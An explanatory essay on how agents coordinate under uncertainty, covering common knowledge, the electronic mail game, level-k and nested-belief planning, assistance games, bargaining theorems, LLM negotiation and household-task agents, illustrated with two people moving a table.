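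An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new about the world. Suppose two people at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that a bell will ring repeatedly until every messy person has wiped their face. Both already knew that someone was messy. At the first ring, neither moves. At the second, both reach for a napkin, because each realises that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped at the first ring. Without the announcement, neither could have relied on the other to reason this way.

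Something is common knowledge between Ana and Ben if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If it were common knowledge that both would go to the table, each would have a decisive reason to go. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social conventions on this idea. But nobody can check an endless list of statements about who knows what, and some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge in this strict sense. These problems would matter less if a long enough part of the list were nearly as good as the whole.

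### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that it may not be. Its two players need to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two coordination games they are playing. In a version set in the flat, with probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, there is a 51 per cent chance that the landlord wants to keep the table and a 49 per cent chance that it has to go. Only Ana finds out which. If the table is staying, neither of them has any reason to lift it. If it has to go, the payoffs are the same as before, except that doing something else is now worth 3 to Ben. He therefore needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that Ana will be at the table, just as she needs to be about him.

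If the table has to go, Ana's phone automatically texts Ben. His phone confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive, which happens to one message in a hundred. Ana and Ben each see only how many messages their own phone has sent.

1. Suppose Ben receives nothing. The probability that the table is staying is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or 99 per cent, so he does something else.
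2. Suppose Ana's phone has sent a text and received no confirmation. Either the text failed, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The text is slightly more likely to have failed, at 50.25 per cent, and in that case Ben is doing something else. The chance that he will come is therefore at most 49.75 per cent, so she packs.
3. Suppose Ben gets the text, his phone confirms it, and he hears nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 50.25 per cent chance that the confirmation failed. Ana would then be in the position described in step 2 and would pack, so he stays away.
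4. The same argument applies to the next message, and to every message after that.

The phones send a hundred messages on average, by which point Ana knows that Ben knows that she knows, through dozens of layers, that the table has to go. She and Ben still never move it, because whoever sent the last message always thinks it slightly more likely that this message was lost than that the reply was lost.

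The result depends on the payoffs. If doing something else is worth 2 to Ben, as it was originally, he needs to be only 40 per cent sure of Ana. There is then an equilibrium in which Ben goes to the table if he gets her text, and Ana goes if she gets his confirmation. Even if he hears nothing after confirming, he can be 49.75 per cent sure that she will be there, which is enough. When the table has to go, they both turn up 98 per cent of the time. (Never going is still an equilibrium too.)

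*Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when the messages are timed more realistically and when there are more players. But in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. For Ana and Ben, too, how the messages are arranged and what each would lose by waiting alone matter more than the number of confirmations.

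### Stopping after a few steps

Behavioural game theorists often assume that people think only a few steps ahead. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule that ignores the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Here is how this works in the flat if level-0 players are equally likely to go to the table or stay away, and doing something else is worth 2 to Ben.

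| Level | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Either |
| 1 | Packs | Goes to lift |
| 2 | Goes to lift | Does something else |
| 3 | Packs | Goes to lift |
| 4 | Goes to lift | Does something else |

Whenever Ana and Ben reason to the same level above 0, one of them ends up waiting alone. Ana does well when she reasons exactly one level above Ben, so reasoning to a higher level doesn't help her unless she also knows his level.

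The rule for level 0 matters just as much. Players at every higher level go to the table if level-0 players always go, and nobody ever goes if level-0 players always carry on with their own work.

### Planning with nested models

Ana can also be unsure of Ben's level and update her estimate of it as she watches him. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning, to include this kind of uncertainty. In a POMDP, the agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. In the extended version, called an interactive POMDP, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of a state of the world and a model of the partner.

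A model of the partner can be simple, such as "Ben chooses each action equally often", or it can include his beliefs, his preferences and an ability to choose well. His beliefs may include a model of Ana, which makes her model of him nested. After each step, Ana has to work out what each possible Ben would have done, what he would then have seen, and how that would have changed his beliefs, including those about her.

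Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting of beliefs to a fixed level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. As in Kadane and Larkey's work, the agent predicts the other's action and chooses a best response to that prediction, without requiring an equilibrium.

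One example is a game in which two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening. Listening correctly indicates where the tiger is 85 per cent of the time. If either agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door for the next round, so anything the agents have heard about its location becomes useless. Each agent can usually hear when the other opens a door.

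An agent that treats its partner as noise always assumes that the partner will open each door 10 per cent of the time. A level-1 agent keeps track of what its partner has probably heard. In a three-round game, after hearing a growl on the left and no door opening, it predicts that its partner will open the left door with probability 0.009 and the right with probability 0.025, because the partner probably isn't sure enough yet to open either. With one round left, both agents expect to do equally well. With two or three, the level-1 agent does better, partly because it takes into account how many rounds its partner has left.

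The computation grows quickly with the level. If the planner considers up to M models at each level, a planner at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. There is probably no efficient general method for solving even one POMDP, and for tasks with no time limit, no algorithm can solve every case. An agent that stops at one level may also fail to predict a partner that reasons further. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that removing the limit doesn't solve this. The agent would have to model the other agent modelling it, and this self-reference makes perfect prediction impossible in general.

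Some planners model what a partner believes about the world, but not what the partner thinks the planner believes. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, which keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to its partner. It searches through combinations of their future actions and observations, and values both reaching its goals and gaining information. In one task, two agents had to swap corners on a grid of nine squares. Without a model of each other, both headed for the centre and got stuck. An agent with the new planner expected its partner to take the centre and went round. In a second task, it left a known apple to its partner and found another. These were illustrative runs without statistics, and the agent already knew its partner's goals.

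### When only the partner knows the goal

Nested reasoning can be especially useful when the partner wants the planner to understand. In an assistance game, both agents pursue the same goal, but only one of them knows what it is at the start. Suppose the flat is Ben's. Ana wants whatever he wants, but she doesn't know what he is taking with him.

Researchers usually call the agent that knows the goal the human and the other the robot. If θ stands for the goal, they choose their policies to maximise the same quantity:

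J(human's policy, robot's policy) = expected sum over time steps t of γᵗ × R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

R is the reward at each step, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. The human's action now matters both because it changes the world and because it gives the robot evidence about θ. A human who takes this into account may choose an action because it is informative, and a robot that knows this can learn more from that action.

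*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass by watching someone who can reach their destination equally well by grass or pavement. If grass is allowed, people who ignore the robot are equally likely to take either route, while people who want to teach it walk on the grass to show that they can. A robot that initially considers both rules equally likely and then sees someone on the pavement should assign probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden if that person is ignoring it, and probability 1 if they are teaching it.

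### Why the robot builds the wrong shape

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much can depend on which of these assumptions the robot makes. In its example, a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, and the human knows whether it should be a square or an L. They have already stacked two blocks. The human will place the third block and the robot the fourth, each either at the side or on top. A square needs both of these blocks at the side, while an L needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team scores +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

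Suppose the goal is a square, and the robot's prior probability for a square is b. The robot assumes that the human chooses as if working alone. Such a human would always start at the side for a square, but would start at the side only half the time for an L. If the human places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives:

P(square | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest the robot's belief in the square can go after one action, even if it assumes that the human never makes mistakes. If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2. With b at 0.2, for example, it is only 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes an L. If the human starts on top, the robot concludes that the goal must be an L and puts its block at the side, so the human cannot get a square either way.

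Ana could make the same mistake if the van had room for two more boxes. Suppose Ben's sister has asked for two boxes of kitchen things, but Ana is 80 per cent sure that she wants one of kitchen things and one of books. If Ben loads a kitchen box, Ana thinks he might have done that even if his sister wanted one of each, so she loads books. If Ben loads books, Ana loads a kitchen box. Either way, his sister gets one of each unless Ben says something.

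### Reading the action as a signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem with a short chain of models:

- The level-0 human acts as if working alone.
- The level-1 robot assumes that the human is at level 0, and usually but not always chooses the response that looks best.
- The level-2 human anticipates how the level-1 robot will respond.
- The level-3 robot, the one that actually acts, interprets what it sees as the choice of a level-2 human.

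Suppose b is 0.2 and the level-1 robot follows the noisily rational rule with β at 1. After a block at the side, it also chooses the side with probability 0.34. After a block on top, it is sure that the goal is an L and makes the mistake of choosing the top with probability only 0.12. The expected score for the level-2 human is therefore:

| Human's block | Goal is a square | Goal is an L |
|---|---|---|
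| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A level-2 human who always picks the better option starts by placing a block at the side for a square and on top for an L. Both starts are equally good for an L if the human is working alone, but starting on top makes the robot less likely to misunderstand. The level-3 robot can therefore infer the goal with certainty from where the human places that block. If the block is at the side, the robot completes the square, however low its prior for a square was.

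The human's action is informative in this example only because the level-1 robot makes mistakes. If that robot never made any, it would complete an L whatever the human did, and the human would have no reason to prefer either action. The human must also choose quite reliably. If the human follows the noisily rational rule with β = 1, placing a block at the side raises the level-3 robot's belief in a square from 0.2 to only 0.31, and the robot still builds an L. With β = 5, its belief rises to 0.71.

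Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the level-3 robot and the level-2 human play the whole game optimally under these conditions:

- For each possible goal, the level-2 human's best actions are different from the best actions for every other goal.
- Signalling costs nothing, so the pair can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both agents choose perfectly, in the limit where their values of β grow without bound.

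The proof also assumes that the human knows the robot's prior. The algorithm checks the first two conditions, and takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each agent. If one action is best for two goals, the robot may need several steps to tell the goals apart, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### What if the human isn't signalling?

Milli and Dragan had already raised an objection to robots that interpret actions this way. They call a human literal if they ignore the robot and pedagogic if they try to teach it, and they label each robot by the kind of human it expects. They prove that, in any game where both agents receive the same payoff, a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human never does better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human. The proof assumes only that each robot responds optimally to the human it expects,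 and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.

The block example shows the difference. These are the average scores when b is 0.2 and the robot that acts always chooses what it thinks is best:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 1.2 | 2 |

The pedagogic robot does worse with a literal human because a human who wants an L starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds a square. With these numbers, the robot should read the block as a signal only if it estimates at least a 50 per cent chance that the human is signalling.

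Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids on a computer. Reaching the goal earned participants 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. Some participants only collected points for themselves. Others knew that another person would watch their route and that they would also be paid for the points that person earned. The watched participants more often visited several safe colours or went in loops to show that tiles were safe.

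The robots had to work out which colours were safe. The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who weren't teaching, as expected. It also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people who were supposed to be teaching. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's. That effect was too small to explain the result, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

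A model that predicts people better can even be worse for working out what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a numerical example that we can adapt to the flat. Ana has watched nine helpers. Of three who liked lifting, two offered to carry and one packed. Of six with bad backs, two packed and four sat down. One model matches these frequencies exactly, so both types are equally likely to pack under it. A second model wrongly predicts that people with bad backs pack two thirds of the time. If Ana starts by treating both types as equally likely, seeing a helper pack doesn't change her beliefs under the first model. Under the second, she becomes 2/3 confident that the helper has a bad back, which was true of two of the three packers. The second model gives the better inference because its error happens to compensate for the error in her prior.

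In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that reads people's actions as signals gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. A person who wants a square can get one from the pedagogic robot by starting at the side, but can't get one from the literal robot. This helps people who know how the robot will respond or have time to learn. But someone who wants an L and starts at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, and Milli and Dragan's participants taught another person without seeing what a robot had learned. Neither study therefore shows whether people would learn the robot's convention with practice. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be easier for people to teach.

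### Assistance games with more possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with small sets of goals, usually about ten or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An AI assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. They share a reward of 1 for each correct change to the blocks and lose 1 for each wrong one.

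Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed model of how people build, instead of a chain of levels, and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. A standard training method, in which the assistant learned directly from its rewards, barely worked. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the person's next action, the total future reward, and the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house. It also produces probabilities for the assistant's next action. The assistant uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and picks the actions that lead to the best ones. Because the network predicts each position separately, it never has to list all the possible houses.

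Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people, using recordings of five people who built houses alone or with a human assistant. The table shows one model of each main kind. A lower prediction error is better.

| Model | Prediction error for people building alone | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
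| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-maximising model built too fast and predicted people badly, while the model that only imitated people built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues used a model that combined imitation with planning, because such models generally produced the best assistants. When they tested the resulting assistant with the same model, it built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that first learned to predict people's actions, and then to imitate a human assistant, built 3 per cent.

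In a study, 16 people each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with each of these two AI assistants, and with an expert human assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

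Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It had learned to treat a small correction as evidence about the whole wall, without reasoning explicitly about what the person expected it to infer. But its model of people stayed fixed during training, so it never trained with people who gradually change how they build as they learn what it responds to.

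## When should the agent ask, propose or commit instead of predicting?

In most of the methods so far, Ana predicts for herself whether Ben will help. She could also ask him, make him an offer or get him to promise. Each of these takes time or requires her to give something up, so she needs to know when it is better than predicting.

### The value of asking

In the original example, Ben sees Ana's move before he acts and always picks his best option. If p, the probability that he likes lifting, is 0.4, starting on the table is worth 4 to Ana and packing is worth 6, so she packs. If she asks first and he answers truthfully, she has a 40 per cent chance of learning that she can count on him, and otherwise she packs:

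0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6

A truthful answer is therefore worth up to 1.6 to her. The value depends on how unsure she is to begin with.

| p | Best she can do without asking | With a truthful answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

His answer is most useful when p is 0.6, where carrying and packing are equally good without it. If going down to the van to ask him lowers her payoff by 1, she should go only if p is between 0.25 and about 0.83.

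Ben has no reason to mislead her. If he likes lifting, he wants her to start on the table, and if he has a bad back, he gets 2 whatever she does. But he might answer carelessly. At p = 0.4, an answer that is right only 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.56, down from 1.6 for one that is always right. Below about 69 per cent accuracy, his answer is worth nothing, because she should pack whatever he says.

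A short instruction can reveal a partner's likely goal earlier than their actions do. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 120 people animations of a human character and a robot working together to fetch one of four coloured gems. Half of the participants also saw an instruction from the character to the robot. In one animation, the instruction was to unlock the blue door, and these participants immediately thought the goal was probably one of the two gems closest to that door. Those who saw only the movements reached a similar view only when the robot unlocked the door, 30 steps in. The instruction didn't name the gem, so participants still needed the movements to tell which of the two it was.

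### Proposals and concessions

Ana can also propose a joint action to Ben, such as "Shall we move the table?", and wait for his reply before she starts. If he likes lifting, he accepts and she gets 10. If he has a bad back, he refuses and she packs, which gives her 6. Her expected utility is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, the same as when she asks and he answers truthfully.

Ana may do better by improving the offer. With a bad back, Ben gets 1 from joining and 2 from doing something else, so he will accept if she adds a favour worth slightly more than 1 to him, such as doing his share of the cleaning. Suppose she loses as much from the favour as he gains. (Their scales have no common unit, so this is an extra assumption.) Ben now accepts whether or not he has a bad back, and Ana gets just under 9. When p is below 0.75, this is better than the 6 + 4p she gets from the plain proposal. At p = 0.4,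 for example, the plain proposal gives her 7.6.

If Ana makes the plain proposal first and Ben expects her to offer the cleaning after a refusal, he will refuse whether or not he has a bad back, so she will learn nothing about his back. A Ben who likes lifting gets 5 by accepting the plain proposal, but slightly more than 6 by pretending to have a bad back and waiting for the better one. If he always replied honestly, making the offers in this order would give Ana almost 9 + p.

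Pretending is risky if Ana might give up after the first refusal. If she makes the second offer with probability q, pretending is worth about 6q + 2(1 − q) to him, which is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. Ana can therefore remove his incentive to pretend by making the second offer slightly less than three quarters of the time. If p is 0.6, this gives her about 9.3, compared with 9 for offering the cleaning at once and 8.4 for never offering it.

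To keep Ben honest, Ana would sometimes have to withhold the second offer even when he really has a bad back and both would gain from it. She would also have to stick to this plan, but Ben has good reason to doubt that she will ever withhold the offer, because she gains almost 3 by making it once he has honestly refused.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private preferences can make some loss of this kind unavoidable. They consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. The theorem says that no way of trading can satisfy all of these conditions without a subsidy from outside:

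- Each trader does best by reporting their value honestly if the other does.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever the object is worth to them.
- The buyer gets the object whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and never otherwise.

The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that the traders care only about their average gain in money and value, not about risk.

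Despite its first condition, the theorem also covers ordinary haggling, in which people don't report their values honestly. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, we can imagine a mediator who asks both traders for their values in confidence and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither trader can gain by lying to this mediator, because otherwise they could have gained by playing the original game differently, and it wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

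For example, suppose that each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the best possible procedure, the traders make a sale only if the object is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. In one such procedure, both traders name a price at the same time, and the object is sold at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from a price of 0.6. The traders miss about 44 per cent of the sales worth making, but these are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84 per cent of the possible gains.

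These traders reason perfectly and have accurate beliefs about how likely each value is. The sales fail because each trader can get a better price by exaggerating, so better models of each other's reasoning wouldn't help.

The theorem doesn't apply to the flat example. Ben's help is worth 4 more to Ana than packing, and he never needs much more than 1 in return, so any fixed concession between 1 and 4 gets the table moved. The theorem would apply if Ana's gain and Ben's cost could each be anything from 0 to 4 and neither knew the other's figure. If all these values were equally likely, even the best procedure would leave the table in the flat whenever her gain exceeded his cost by less than 1.

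The result can also fail when only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every sale worth making. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the traders dislike risk enough, or if gaining or losing money has a large enough effect on how much they value the object.

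### How automated negotiators estimate what a partner will accept

Negotiating programs face Ana's problem with more options. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes such programs as usually having a strategy for making offers, a rule for accepting them, and a model of the other side. Its own model estimates the opponent's preferences from how often each option appears in the opponent's offers. If almost all of Ben's proposals have them finishing by four o'clock, finishing early probably matters to him.

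Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, also use what the other side says. Their negotiator considers many hypotheses about how much a partner cares about each issue and which options it prefers. After each round, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | offer, statement) is proportional to P(offer | hypothesis) × P(statement | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

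For offers, the method assumes that a partner starts by demanding a lot and gradually concedes. An offer supports a hypothesis about the partner's preferences if its value to the partner under that hypothesis is about what the partner should be demanding at that stage. For statements, a language model works out which issue or option the partner is talking about and whether the partner is for or against it. The method assumes that the probability of a partner saying an issue is important equals that issue's share of the total weight. For example, Ana may think that the finishing time has either 60 or 20 per cent of the weight in Ben's preferences. If Ben says that he wants to finish early, the first hypothesis becomes three times as likely relative to the second as it was before.

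Konishi and colleagues tested this in simulated negotiations over a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. The language model GPT-4.1 ran all the parties. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone, and 21 to at least five parties, including two with a veto. The table shows the results of 500 negotiations for each method, with all parties in a negotiation using the same method.

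| How the parties estimate preferences | All six agree | At least five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, from offers and statements | 62% | 89% |
| Bayes' rule, from offers only | 56% | 92% |
| The language model guesses the scores | 32% | 69% |
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% |

The structure provided by Bayes' rule made more difference than the extra information in the statements. When only the leading party estimated preferences, statements raised the rate of full agreement from 45 to 46 per cent. The method also assumes that statements are broadly truthful, so Ben could fool it by pretending to have a bad back. And it doesn't estimate the lowest offer each partner would accept, which Ana needs to know to choose her concession.

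Other recent work on language models addresses these gaps. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiating agent must privately state its estimate of the other side's limit at every turn. Researchers can then distinguish an agent that misjudges its partner from one that judges correctly but bargains badly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies honesty and credulity by varying which agents know each other's limits. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model simulates the opponent based on the negotiation so far, so the agent can test moves before making them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models bargaining over supply contracts with a rational Bayesian benchmark. The more capable models obtained more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

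### Commitments

If Ben promises to help with the table, Ana can rely on him without knowing whether he likes lifting. At p = 0.4, she should start on the table if she thinks he would keep his promise more than one time in three even if he had a bad back, because the probability that he joins would then be above 0.6.

Michael and Pacherie argue that commitments can reduce motivational, instrumental and common ground uncertainty. Ben's promise to take the heavy end after lunch also settles who does what and when, and because he makes it openly, both partners know that they are counting on it. Michael and Pacherie distinguish the recipient of a commitment from its audience. If Peter tells his family that he has decided to exercise more, they are only an audience and may tease him if he doesn't, but if he promises them, they are recipients and are entitled to hold him to it.

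A promise helps Ana only if she has reason to believe it. Michael and Pacherie illustrate this with an example from the philosopher David Hume. Two farmers, Sally and Frank, need each other's help with the harvest, and Sally's corn ripens first. Frank realises that once he has helped her, she will have nothing to gain by helping him, so he doesn't help. She doesn't help him either, and both lose corn. The same could happen in the flat. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that he has a bad back, and he offers to help with the table in the afternoon if she moves his wardrobe in the morning. By the afternoon his wardrobe will be in the van, and helping will be worth 1 to him while doing something else will be worth 2.

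The farmers could sign a contract with a large fine for breaking it, and in the flat, any fine that costs Ben more than 1 would be enough. But people don't usually sign contracts before going for a walk together, and they mostly keep to such arrangements anyway. Michael and Pacherie examine two philosophical accounts of joint action that might explain why they do.

On Bratman's account, an intention is already a commitment to act. A rational person looks for the means to carry out an intention, keeps it consistent with their other plans, and doesn't reconsider it without a good reason. A shared intention consists of individual intentions that fit together, and each person intends the activity to happen partly through the other's intention. So if Ben intends to move the table with Ana, she can expect him not to drop the plan without a good reason.

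Michael and Pacherie object that a rational person should reconsider when their interests change. If Ben's back starts to hurt at lunchtime, his rationality doesn't assure Ana that he will still do his part. Bratman can reply that a habit of not constantly reconsidering is reasonable, but Michael and Pacherie think this covers only minor changes in circumstances. It also doesn't explain why a promise to another person should be any more reliable than a private decision.

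The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention are jointly committed to act as if they were a single agent. They create this commitment by each openly expressing readiness for it, and neither can cancel it alone. In her example, two people walking up a hill both no longer want to reach the top, but neither has said so. She says they still share the intention to get there, and each would be entitled to complain if the other turned back. For Gilbert, these obligations come from the joint commitment, not from morality or individual rationality. Joint commitments are credible because people tend to do what they are obliged to.

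Gilbert's account explains why Ben's promise to Ana differs from a private decision, but Michael and Pacherie find it incomplete because it doesn't explain why, or under what conditions, people are motivated to meet their obligations. Ana needs that explanation to judge whether Ben will keep his promise when his back hurts.

Their own explanation is that people expect to feel guilty or ashamed if they break a promise, and that they care about their reputations and what others expect of them. These feelings work like the fine in the contract. If feeling bad about letting Ana down would lower Ben's payoff by more than 1, he will join her despite his back. Guilt and reputation can also keep people cooperating without any promise, but a promise creates a new expectation or draws attention to an existing one.

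Michael and Pacherie cite an experiment in which three-year-olds protested more when an adult abandoned a game after explicitly agreeing to play than when there had been no agreement. Two-year-olds showed no such difference. Michael and Pacherie knew of no experiment that directly tested whether people become more confident of someone's cooperation after making their own expectations known. In *Joint actions, commitments and the need to belong*, Fernandez-Castro and Pacherie (2021) argue that the need to form lasting bonds with others is a more basic motive than guilt or reputation, and it appears earlier in childhood.

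On any of these explanations, Ana still has to know something about what motivates Ben. But she may find it easier to judge whether he keeps his word than whether he likes lifting, because she can use his record with promises about unrelated things.

A planner also has to respond when a partner doesn't do as agreed. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish predicting that someone will do something from expecting it because they owe it to you. If a friend who always orders beer orders wine, you may be surprised, but you won't demand an explanation. They propose that a museum robot guiding a visitor should treat the visitor as having agreed to follow it. If the visitor stops, the robot should stop too, look back and ask whether everything is all right. If the robot is going too fast, it should apologise and slow down. They had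 not yet built this into a robot.

### Informing a partner through action

When talking is difficult, an agent can inform its partner by how it moves. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulated two agents that had to press the same button, red or blue, in a maze. One agent, the leader, knew which button was correct. Its shortest route took three steps, but the first two were the same for both buttons. A five-step route around the edge revealed the leader's goal from the start.

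Like Pitliya and colleagues' planner, these agents value both reaching the goal and reducing uncertainty. The leader's model covers the pair's goal, so the leader also values reducing the follower's uncertainty. Over 100 repetitions, leaders mostly took the longer, informative route in the early rounds and switched to the shorter one by about round ten, as followers became more certain of the goal. When Maisto and colleagues removed the value of reducing uncertainty, leaders took the informative route less often and the pairs' success rate rose more slowly.

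In another simulation, neither agent knew the goal, and a round succeeded if both chose the same button, whatever its colour. The agents usually settled on a colour by watching each other. When they could learn only from whether each round had succeeded, they kept switching colours and did much worse.

The leaders behaved like people in an earlier experiment with a similar maze, who took the direct route mainly when they thought their partner was no longer uncertain. Ana could likewise signal her plan by fetching the lifting straps before she goes to the table, if Ben can see her. The detour is worthwhile only while he is unsure of her plans, and telling him is probably quicker if he is within earshot.

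### Observing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, compared three ways for language-model agents to coordinate without discussing their plans. Two agents, one playing a robot and the other a human, did 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving plates to the kitchen. The researchers switched each of these on or off:

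- When the agents are in the same room, each can see what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple.
- When the agents are in the same room, they automatically share what they know about where objects are and what state they are in.
- Before choosing its own action, each agent has to predict its partner's next one.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2, which completed the most tasks of the four language models tested. Wasted effort is the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily.

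| What the agents have | Success without predicting | Steps without predicting | Wasted effort without predicting | Success with predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 3857 | 38.2% | 75.2% |
| Shared object knowledge | 82.2% | 2951 | 34.8% | 75.6% |
| Sight of the partner | 83.6% | 3112 | 28.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2794 | 27.5% | 80.0% |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models. Sharing object knowledge shortened tasks by up to 25 per cent and hardly changed the success rate of the three stronger models. For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, sharing object knowledge alone lowered success from 60.9 to 54.3 per cent, while sharing it and letting the model see its partner raised success to 62.3 per cent. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model couldn't identify its partner as the cause of the changes it learned about. If so, labelling shared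 information with its source might help.

Making the agents predict lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. It also lowered the rate in all four further comparisons in which the agents knew where everything was. Even then, they named the type of their partner's next action correctly less than half the time. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents acted too soon on wrong predictions and left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. Ana would make the second mistake if she left the kitchen unpacked because she predicted Ben would pack it.

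This doesn't show that prediction is harmful in general. The agents made their predictions as part of a longer prompt, which may itself have affected their performance, and none of the four models is among today's strongest. Goel and colleagues' kitchen agent did slightly better in one test with a prediction of its partner's task than without one. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that robots check a prediction about a person by observation before acting on it. Their agents couldn't tell each other what they intended to do, so the study doesn't show how much asking or agreeing would have helped.
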